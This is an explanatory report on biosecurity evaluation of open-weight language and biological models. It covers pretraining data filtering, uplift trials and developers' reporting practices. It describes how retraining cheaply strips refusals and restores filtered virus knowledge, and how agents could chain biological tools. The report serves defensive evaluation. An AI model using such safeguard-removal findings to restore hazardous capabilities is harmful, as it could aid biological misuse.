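Refusal tests may also become less informative as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The gap in dangerous capabilities between the two versions widened with model size. These models are older, but the pattern makes sense because a larger model usually has more knowledge to withhold when it refuses.

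### Filtering the pretraining data

Because retraining can undo most safeguards added to a finished model, some developers also filter the pretraining data.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving. They removed the refusals from both models and found no clear difference in biology performance. OpenAI did not say how much text its filter removed or how well it worked, so the comparison does not show whether filtering fails in general.

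*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more transparent experiment. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and amount of training, and differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered their data.

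The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list taken from scientific papers on sensitive biology. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so that stage lost only 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

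The researchers couldn't responsibly test the models on instructions for real weapons, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together.

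On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although some safeguards added after training worked slightly better there. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text, over 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading rival method, but did not reduce the filtered models' ignorance of biology.

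The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 and are fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

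O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a user supplies the missing knowledge, using 1,000 questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. A person who can find the right paper may need the model less, though a capable model could still explain the paper and apply it.

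The largest uncertainty is whether filtering, which worked in these small models, would also work in much larger ones. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the small models, and had far more training. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The one published comparison in a large model showed no benefit from a milder measure. The small models also could not act as agents or analyse images, and the exam tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot.

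A developer that relies on filtering should therefore still run a worst-case test on the finished model. The test should include retraining the model on the removed subjects and giving it access to relevant documents, since a refusal test or a closed-book exam would miss the weaknesses that O'Brien and colleagues found.

### Human uplift trials

All these experiments measured models' answers, while human uplift trials test whether the answers help people. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that the early trials were small. RAND and Anthropic ran several of them, and larger trials followed in 2026.

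| Trial | Participants | Type of task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN questions | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Small group | Weapons acquisition | 2.53 times the score without it |
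| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory. The participants were ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each participant tried to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin.

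The difference of three successes to one could easily be luck. Four of the ten people succeeded at the first attempt. If the model made no difference, at least three of those four would still be in the model group by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate.

The pilot was more useful for its lessons about how to run such a trial. In an early version of the study, a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future trials should choose a task that few people can finish without AI, because a task that everyone completes cannot reveal uplift. They also recommend dividing the task into independent parts, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. They think uplift trials will usually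 be too small for standard statistical tests and that detailed observation is more valuable.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was 15 times larger but still had this problem. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial like this would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

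Other results from the same trial favoured the models. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A difference in success rates this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the models helped modestly, although the researchers examined many outcomes and some were likely to look favourable by chance.

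The models were least useful for assembling DNA, a task that required participants to select the correct fragments and materials. The models often gave wrong sequences, and novices could not tell. Participants who used the models more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models had helped, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

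Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect partly because their tasks suited the models. Ten of their participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, so the study's "novices" were new to biology but not necessarily to technical work.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that used a more relevant baseline than the internet alone. Before releasing its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, the American company compared the help people got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, which was already available. This design measures marginal risk directly, but it needs more participants than a comparison with the internet because the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller.

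### Whether test scores predict harm

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure the real danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues found that many studies were speculative or had immature methods, and concluded that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk. They asked for tests based on a clear account of how an attacker would cause harm. Researchers have since run larger and better-designed trials, but Peppin and colleagues' criticism still applies to a developer that publishes a benchmark score without saying which attacker it has in mind.

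In 2025, Epoch AI researchers Ho and Berg raised the more specific doubt, which Hong and colleagues cite, that benchmarks do not measure the hands-on skill needed to carry out a protocol. The laboratory trial supports them and suggests that a model's exam score is a poor estimate of what a novice can do alone at a laboratory bench. Participants who used models that had done well on biology exams, with the external safety filters turned off, did not complete the core tasks more often than the internet group.

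The exam is still relevant, because part of the gap came from how people used the models. Hong's novices often got wrong DNA designs from chatbots, but the AI agents that Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested in *ABC-Bench* beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. One of those agents ran on o4-mini, a model from the same period as the trial. Better tools could let a model do some of the work the novices failed to do, although an attacker would still need equipment, materials and a good deal of practical judgement.

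Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise bad answers. A finding that novices gain little is almost no evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, and that biologist is much closer than a novice to being able to do harm.

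The usual reply to the sceptics, that an untested risk should not be assumed to be low, is partly right. A trial with a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds cannot show that a model is safe, and Hong and colleagues say that their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate. Their pooled analysis does give a rough upper limit of a 2.6-fold increase for a typical task, but only for novices using mid-2025 models. An increase of that size could also matter a great deal if enough people tried.

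But the reply doesn't show that the risk is high either. If every failure to find harm counted only as a reason for more testing, no result could clear a model for release. A developer needs to say beforehand what result would be reassuring enough, and OpenAI kept its criterion for gpt-oss private.

Worst-case capability tests can clear low-scoring models with some confidence. If a model cannot find the mistake in a written protocol even after its developer has trained it to do so, it is unlikely to guide a novice past the same mistake in a laboratory. A high score is harder to interpret, because a novice using the model may still fail in the laboratory for other reasons, so it shows only that the model needs a closer look.

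An uplift trial could examine this more closely, but waiting for the results would delay an open-weight release by months. Participants in Hong's trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released several newer models.

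## Experiments on biological models

A protein or genome model takes in a sequence and returns another sequence or a score. It cannot answer questions or refuse requests, so question benchmarks and refusal tests don't apply to it. Chan and colleagues point out that refusal training only suits a model that can represent what its user intends. A genome model receives only a string of letters that stand for DNA, which doesn't show whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. Developers can choose the training data, restrict access to the model or screen its outputs, but only the choice of data still has any effect once the weights are public.

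### What evaluators measure instead

Evaluators often start with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. It equals *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss, where the loss on each letter is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct letter. DNA has four letters, so a genome model that always gives each letter equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model would score 1. A model that scores close to 4 on human viruses has learned very little about their genomes.

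Another common test measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. Biologists have published experiments that measured how thousands of small changes to a viral protein affected its function. The evaluator uses the model to rank the same changes and compares its ranking with the experimental one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

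These tests are safe to run because the measurements already exist and nobody has to make or alter a virus. However, they measure how well a model predicts, while the main worry is that it could help design a virus. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that an average score may mislead, because an attacker can tolerate far more failures than a vaccine developer can. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally proposes a workable, very unfamiliar virus could be more worrying than one with a better average. Chan and colleagues add that a model can do well on some sequence tests by using simple features such as a sequence's length or its mix of letters. Evaluators should check that the score holds up when they control for these features.

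### How the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 justified open weights

The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. The developers had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). Black and colleagues quote the developers as wanting to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team also made sure the model would not give productive answers to queries about these pathogens.

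To test whether the exclusion had worked, the developers measured Evo 2's perplexity on the excluded viruses, how well it predicted the effects of mutations and how well it generated viral proteins. The model had a higher perplexity on these viruses than on viruses that infect bacteria, which were in its training data. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when the researchers prompted it for the excluded viruses. The peer-reviewed account, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, when the weights had been public for a year.

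ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. In *ESM3*, the company promises to rigorously evaluate its models' risks before public deployment and argues that sharing research and code helps people understand and reduce risk. The largest ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters, but the company published the weights of one with only 1.4 billion. The public therefore received a less capable model, since EvolutionaryScale had found that larger versions solved harder design problems.

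EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that, for the open version, the company also removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins list, which covers dangerous pathogens and poisons. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. In the developers' tests, the exclusion made the open model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its results on other proteins.

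Both teams reasoned that a model trained without data on dangerous viruses cannot help anyone design them, so its weights are safe to publish. Their tests supported the claim about design for the models as released, but did not cover what someone could do by fine-tuning the weights on the excluded data. Even without fine-tuning, ESM3 may be more capable with hazardous proteins than those tests suggested. Chan and colleagues cite later red-teaming in which researchers often got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins despite the exclusion.

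Other developers have relied on argument alone. *Protein Set Transformer* is a model of viral proteins. Its developers kept human viruses in the training data but judged the biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans. They thought this would limit those viruses' influence on the model.

### BioRiskEval

In October 2025, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and several other institutions published BioRiskEval, a set of tests. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* examines whether data exclusion still works against an attacker who has the weights. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 from three perspectives.

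| Perspective | Test material | Evo 2 as released | After fine-tuning on viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling (perplexity) | About 10.2 million sequences from human viruses | Worse than on harmless DNA | Equal to harmless DNA for close relatives of the new training data; little or no gain for more distant ones |
| Effects of mutations (Spearman's correlation) | 156,178 mutations in 16 datasets | 0.034 | 0.164 |
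| Virulence, or how deadly a strain is (Pearson's correlation) | 369 records of influenza in mice | 0.46, using the model's internal values | About 5% higher |

When the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species in a genus (a group of closely related species), its perplexity on a held-out species from that genus fell to the level of harmless DNA. This took less than an hour on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. A developer therefore gains little by excluding a single dangerous species but keeping its relatives in the training data. Fine-tuning on one genus helped much less with a different genus. In one case a much longer run cut perplexity by about 20%, and in another it made no significant difference.

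On predicting the effects of mutations, fine-tuning brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. But ESM-2 performs poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and a correlation of 0.164 explains less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. The researchers call the correlations modest and say that attackers could not readily exploit the model's current abilities.

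Most surprisingly, the researchers could predict the measured effects of mutations almost as well without fine-tuning. They used a simple formula, fitted to predict these effects from the numbers inside the unmodified Evo 2, and reached a correlation of 0.159. They concluded that the model already contained some of the excluded knowledge, even though its ordinary outputs did not show it. Evo 2 might have learned this from general patterns in the DNA of other organisms.

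Their control experiment makes this conclusion less striking. They repeated the exercise with Llama 3.1, a language model with no special training on DNA, and Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, which implies a score of about 0.10 for Llama. Much of Evo 2's score may therefore have come from the examples used to fit the formula. For virulence, the same comparison implies a score of about 0.26 for Llama, against 0.46 for Evo 2. Evo 2 clearly held some extra information, but the virulence formula was fitted to just 37 training examples from one type of virus.

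The virulence test also showed that perplexity can be a misleading measure of risk. Fine-tuning on influenza greatly reduced the model's perplexity but hardly improved its predictions of virulence, so an evaluator could have reported a large change in risk or almost none, depending on which of the two they measured.

### A second test of Evo 2

Black and colleagues, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Stanford, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses. They fine-tuned another copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, to check whether extra training of any kind would have the same effect. They set aside 12 human viruses for testing and withheld details of their method for safety reasons.

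Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses in the new training data, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the 12 unseen viruses. The control copy scored 3.73 on the unseen viruses, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The model had mostly learned the genomes it was trained on, with at best a small gain on others.

The researchers then tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus that causes Covid-19 escape the immune system. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original Evo 2 and the control copy did no better than chance, and the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. EVEscape, a public tool built for this purpose, scored 0.8.

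For this task, the marginal risk of an altered Evo 2 looks small, because an attacker could get better predictions from an existing tool. Black and colleagues note that a single fine-tuned model might be useful for a much wider range of harmful tasks, which they did not test. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

They call for "rule-out" evaluations, which are tests sensitive enough to show that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Most current red-teaming can only confirm that a danger exists. A rule-out test for a genome model would have to cover sequence design as well as prediction, and neither their study nor BioRiskEval tested design.

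### The UK AI Security Institute's controlled comparison

Studies of Evo 2 cannot show how much the exclusion achieved, because there is no version trained on the complete data to compare it with. AISI and its partners made such a comparison possible by training their own models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They used the design of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and at each size trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. Every model had the same amount of training, so differences between models of the same size came mainly from the filter.

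ESM-2 was a sensible choice because many other models derive from it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of them by fine-tuning an existing model, and ESM-2 was by far the most common starting point.

The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the data. The mildest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. The researchers tested how well the models could predict hidden parts of a protein, rank the effects of mutations, and identify which parts of a folded protein touch.

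Filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins. In the models with 650 million parameters, the mildest filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 11% and the strictest by about 17%, while perplexity on other proteins changed by less than 1%. On mutations in viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.124 in the largest one. It had no clear effect on that test in the smaller models, which did poorly even without filtering. The largest filtered model was also 2.8 percentage points less precise at finding contacts in viral proteins and slightly more precise on other proteins.

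The strictest filter removed 42 times as much data as the mildest, but its effect was only about 1.6 times as large. In AISI's models, about a thousandth of the data accounted for a good part of the models' knowledge of viruses. A small share of human viruses in the training data is therefore weak evidence of low risk, which weakens the argument made for Protein Set Transformer.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. A model trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071, or 36% as much, though its gain on other proteins was 99% of the unfiltered model's. A developer who tests a filter only on a small model could therefore underestimate its effect on the full-sized one.

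The averages combine very different results for different virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had harmed predictions about mutations. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by 0.018. A developer could truthfully report that filtering had reduced a model's knowledge of viruses even if its predictions for some important ones had hardly changed.

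Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. At every size, the models regained the average performance of their unfiltered counterparts at predicting sequences and ranking mutations. Larger models needed more computing to recover, but even for the largest it cost only $47 to $79. The models became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral proteins.

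Even ordinary scientific use undid part of the filter's effect. Training the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

AISI's team describes filtering as moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. The cost estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the sequences, but most of these are public. This is an important difference from language models, for which dangerous text is harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that, with suitable data, reversing the filter O'Brien and colleagues built for a language model would also cost less than $100.

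The researchers trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so it might have been larger in a fully trained model. They tested only one model design, which is relatively weak on viruses, and did not test other attacks that might need fewer resources than full fine-tuning. They also withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, which was prudent but makes the results harder for others to check.

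### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

AISI and BioRiskEval both found that an attacker with the weights and the excluded data can recover much of what a filter removed. The costs were also similar. At the price AISI assumed for computing, the BioRiskEval team's longest run on mutations would have cost about $116. Black and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of the same recovery, and they are not fully independent of AISI's because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both studies.

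The two teams disagree more about what filtering achieves before anyone tampers with the model. BioRiskEval says that current filtering may not be particularly effective, partly because it found useful information inside the unmodified Evo 2. AISI also examined its models' internal values, in the test of which parts of a protein touch, and found that filtering had reduced the information in them. Both findings can be true, since a filter may reduce what a model learns without eliminating it. AISI's finding is better evidence of a filter's effect because it compares models that differ only in their training data, whereas BioRiskEval had to compare Evo 2 with a protein model of a different design.

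The evidence on how well models generalise from one virus to another is more consistent. BioRiskEval found that they generalised easily between close relatives and poorly between more distant ones. In AISI's experiments, leaving some virus families out of the training data mostly affected performance on those families alone. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to the most sensitive data, because a model cannot easily make up for a missing family by training on others. Restrictions could do little about sequences that are already public, but they could cover new ones.

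Based on these experiments, a worst-case test before the release of a biological model trained on filtered data should include fine-tuning on the excluded data, as it should for a filtered language model. The developer should report results separately for each virus family. The developer should also train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, at least at a moderate size, to measure the filter's effect.

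It would still be hard to decide whether the model had passed. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links a change in these scores to a change in biological risk. Nobody knows whether a correlation of 0.2 is harmless or 0.4 is dangerous. Until someone establishes that link, a developer can show that a new model is no better than existing ones, but has no agreed threshold for absolute risk.

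Filtering is still worth doing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says such measures slow down or deter attackers without blocking them outright. A filter stops someone who downloads the model but doesn't know how to retrain it. However, the same knowledge of viruses helps researchers design vaccines, so a legitimate laboratory that needs it has to do the extra training itself.

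### Language-model agents that operate biological tools

All these tests assume a user who can run a biological model, and usually one who can retrain it. That takes skill in both biology and programming. In a study published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether language-model agents could supply some of that skill. They used four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and three open-weight ones, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

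The agents first had to choose the right tool for a task. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on 32 questions about what tools do, with 53 tools to choose from. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones. All the models did worse on 29 questions that described a risky project, partly because the closed models often refused to answer. These questions may also have been harder, so the drop does not prove that the agents struggled to apply their knowledge.

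The researchers then gave the agents the code for two tools and asked them to run it. With EVEscape, the agents had to reproduce results from the tool's original paper, after the researchers removed the relevant tables. With the open version of ESM3, they had to redesign either a harmless fluorescent protein or a protein from the influenza virus.

Agents that attempted the EVEscape task could usually do it, but not every time. When they failed, it was often because of a single misstep or a small calculation error. Lee and colleagues think a person checking the work, even one unfamiliar with the tool, might have prevented many of these failures, but they did not test this. Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help.

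Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored low, but they refused so often that the researchers could not properly measure the models' ability without safeguards. Both declined every request involving a protein from the Lassa virus.

The study covers only the first steps of misuse. The researchers scored the ESM3 task on whether the agent ran the tool properly and did not check whether the resulting proteins would function, so the experiment did not test how well EvolutionaryScale's data exclusion worked. The study also had no comparison group of people working without an agent, so it did not measure uplift.

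Agents that can operate biological models weaken the case for testing each model alone. A language model may be unable to design a protein, and a biological model may be too difficult for most people to use, but an agent that operates the biological model could overcome both limits. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, in which a risk comes from linking tools that evaluators have assessed separately. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agents that could coordinate several tools across a whole project. The Forum expects such combinations to help less skilled users and to let skilled ones develop more advanced threats.

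When an agent uses a biological model, any refusal has to come from the agent, because the biological model cannot refuse. In RAND's test of tool selection, the open-weight agents refused much less often than the closed ones. GovAI warns that language models can also help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. If so, the low computing costs that AISI reported become more important, because a lack of technical skill would hold back fewer people.

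Chan and colleagues recommend testing the complete combination of agent and tools. It is unclear who should do this, since a university group that builds a protein model cannot control which agents people use with it, and a better agent may appear a month after release. The group could at least test its model with the strongest open-weight agent available at the time, since anyone who downloads the model will be able to try the same pairing.

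## How often developers report testing

No public register lists the biosecurity tests that developers run before releasing a model, so researchers who want to know how common these tests are have to count what they find in model cards, technical reports and company policies. Their counts measure reporting rather than testing. A developer reports a test by publishing enough for outsiders to know which model it assessed and what it found. A company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing about it, or publish a page on safety without having tested anything.

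### Leading open-weight language models

RAND's review by Paskov and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often developers report testing. It covered 37 open-weight families released from 2025 to April 2026. One met all four of RAND's approaches, and most met none. "Most" means at least 19, so at most 17 families met some but not all.

RAND published these four approaches together with the results, so developers could not have designed their tests to match them. A company might have run an ordinary biology exam on its model and still have used none of the four. The review is therefore good evidence that developers seldom adapt their tests to open weights, but weaker evidence about how many ran any biosecurity test.

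In a journal paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues used a smaller sample and an easier standard. On October 15, 2025, they ranked organisations on Hugging Face by total downloads, kept the top ten that had released a general model that year, and took the most popular model from each. If one document covered several sizes of a model, they counted the family once. The list includes Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, as well as less famous models such as IBM's Granite 3.3.

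They then searched each family's technical report or model card for five kinds of safety technique that suit open weights.

| Technique | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
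| Methods for tracing copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

The review counted even a single sentence as a mention. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on training data, while Granite 3.3 had a whole section. Some descriptions concerned data for the later stages of training, and filtering that data is less useful against an attacker than filtering the pretraining data. The review also covered every kind of safety, so it would count a developer who had removed only violent or sexual text the same as one who had removed virology papers.

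The review left out separate filter programs because users can switch them off. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all published such programs, so a blank entry in the table does not mean that a company ignored safety. Casper and colleagues suggest that when a document does not mention a technique, the developer may not be using it, may be using it without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work.

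Both reviews found a single exception, but they share an author and both cover models released in 2025, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Keywords in 500 model cards

A larger study found words related to CBRN risks in the model cards of 256 of 500 models (51.2%), a figure that looks far more encouraging. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The researchers searched the cards for words from twelve risk categories in a NIST document on generative AI. Only the information security category matched more cards than CBRN, with 288.

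The CBRN word list matched 256 of the 500 model cards, but a match does not show that a model had a weapons test. The list contains "biolog", "chemi", "nuclear" and "weapon". It also contains any word beginning with "capabilit" or "danger", so a card that praises a model's "reasoning capabilities", a very common phrase in model cards, counts as a match. The study did not record how many of the 256 matched only on such general words.

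The method can also miss tests, because a developer may put its results in a technical report and leave them out of the model card. The count could therefore be higher or lower than the actual number of tested models.

Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often consist of general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing what was tested or the conditions under which safeguards failed. How much a card covered depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the safety words, while Qwen cards contained few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in coverage, so heavy use apparently does not push developers to document their models better.

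A count of documents can differ substantially from what companies do. The researchers found an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, for 106 of the 500 models (21.2%). They left out Alibaba's policy for the 96 Qwen models (19.2% of the sample) because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would have raised the total to 202 models (40.4%).

### Releases by Chinese companies

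The largest count covers nine Chinese companies that now supply many of the leading open-weight models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that these companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters story about the SemiAnalysis report.

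SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of those releases (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result the firm could match to a model.

Nine is the most relevant figure for pre-release testing, because a result published months after release cannot help anyone decide whether to release the weights. Some of the other 22 results may still come from tests that the companies ran before launch and reported only afterwards.

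The sample partly explains the low percentages. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, and many of these were presumably small models or minor variants that would not require a full biosecurity test under any proposal. The period also begins in 2021, before such safety reports were common anywhere. A count limited to each company's strongest model in 2026 would better reflect current practice.

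Some Chinese models have also had tests that can't be included in this kind of count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an article in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that the institute's tests have identified high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. Readers therefore can't match those results to models. If all 15 models were among SemiAnalysis's 857, none had another published result, and CAICT had named them, the share with a matched result would have risen from 3.6% to 5.4%, which is still low. An outside institute's test may also come after a model's release.

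### The STREAM standard

Published test reports may lack the detail needed to be useful. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

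The first version has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic marking, so at most 23 usually apply to any one test. They fall into six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should explain which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying or reassuring, and what a typical question looks like.
- **Construction and marking.** It should give the number and type of questions and explain how the developer marked the answers.
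- **Conditions of the test.** It should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to get the best performance from it.
- **Results.** It should give average or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison.** It should set the scores beside those of human experts, or explain why it uses another comparison.
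- **Interpretation.** It should state the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some details could help an attacker, so the standard lets a developer withhold them from the public. The developer instead shows them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

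STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself, so a company could score well by fully describing an easy and irrelevant test. The criterion on active safeguards is the most important for open weights, but it requires only disclosure. A developer could apparently satisfy it by stating that it tested the model with refusals left on. The first version of STREAM also does not cover expert red-teaming or human uplift trials.

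*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases two analysts scored each test separately, and then all three authors settled the differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

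Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to meeting all 16. Counting criteria met only in part, OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its test of faulty laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

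None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, did not fully describe how the testers had tried to bring out the models' abilities, and did not state what specific evidence would have shown their conclusions wrong.

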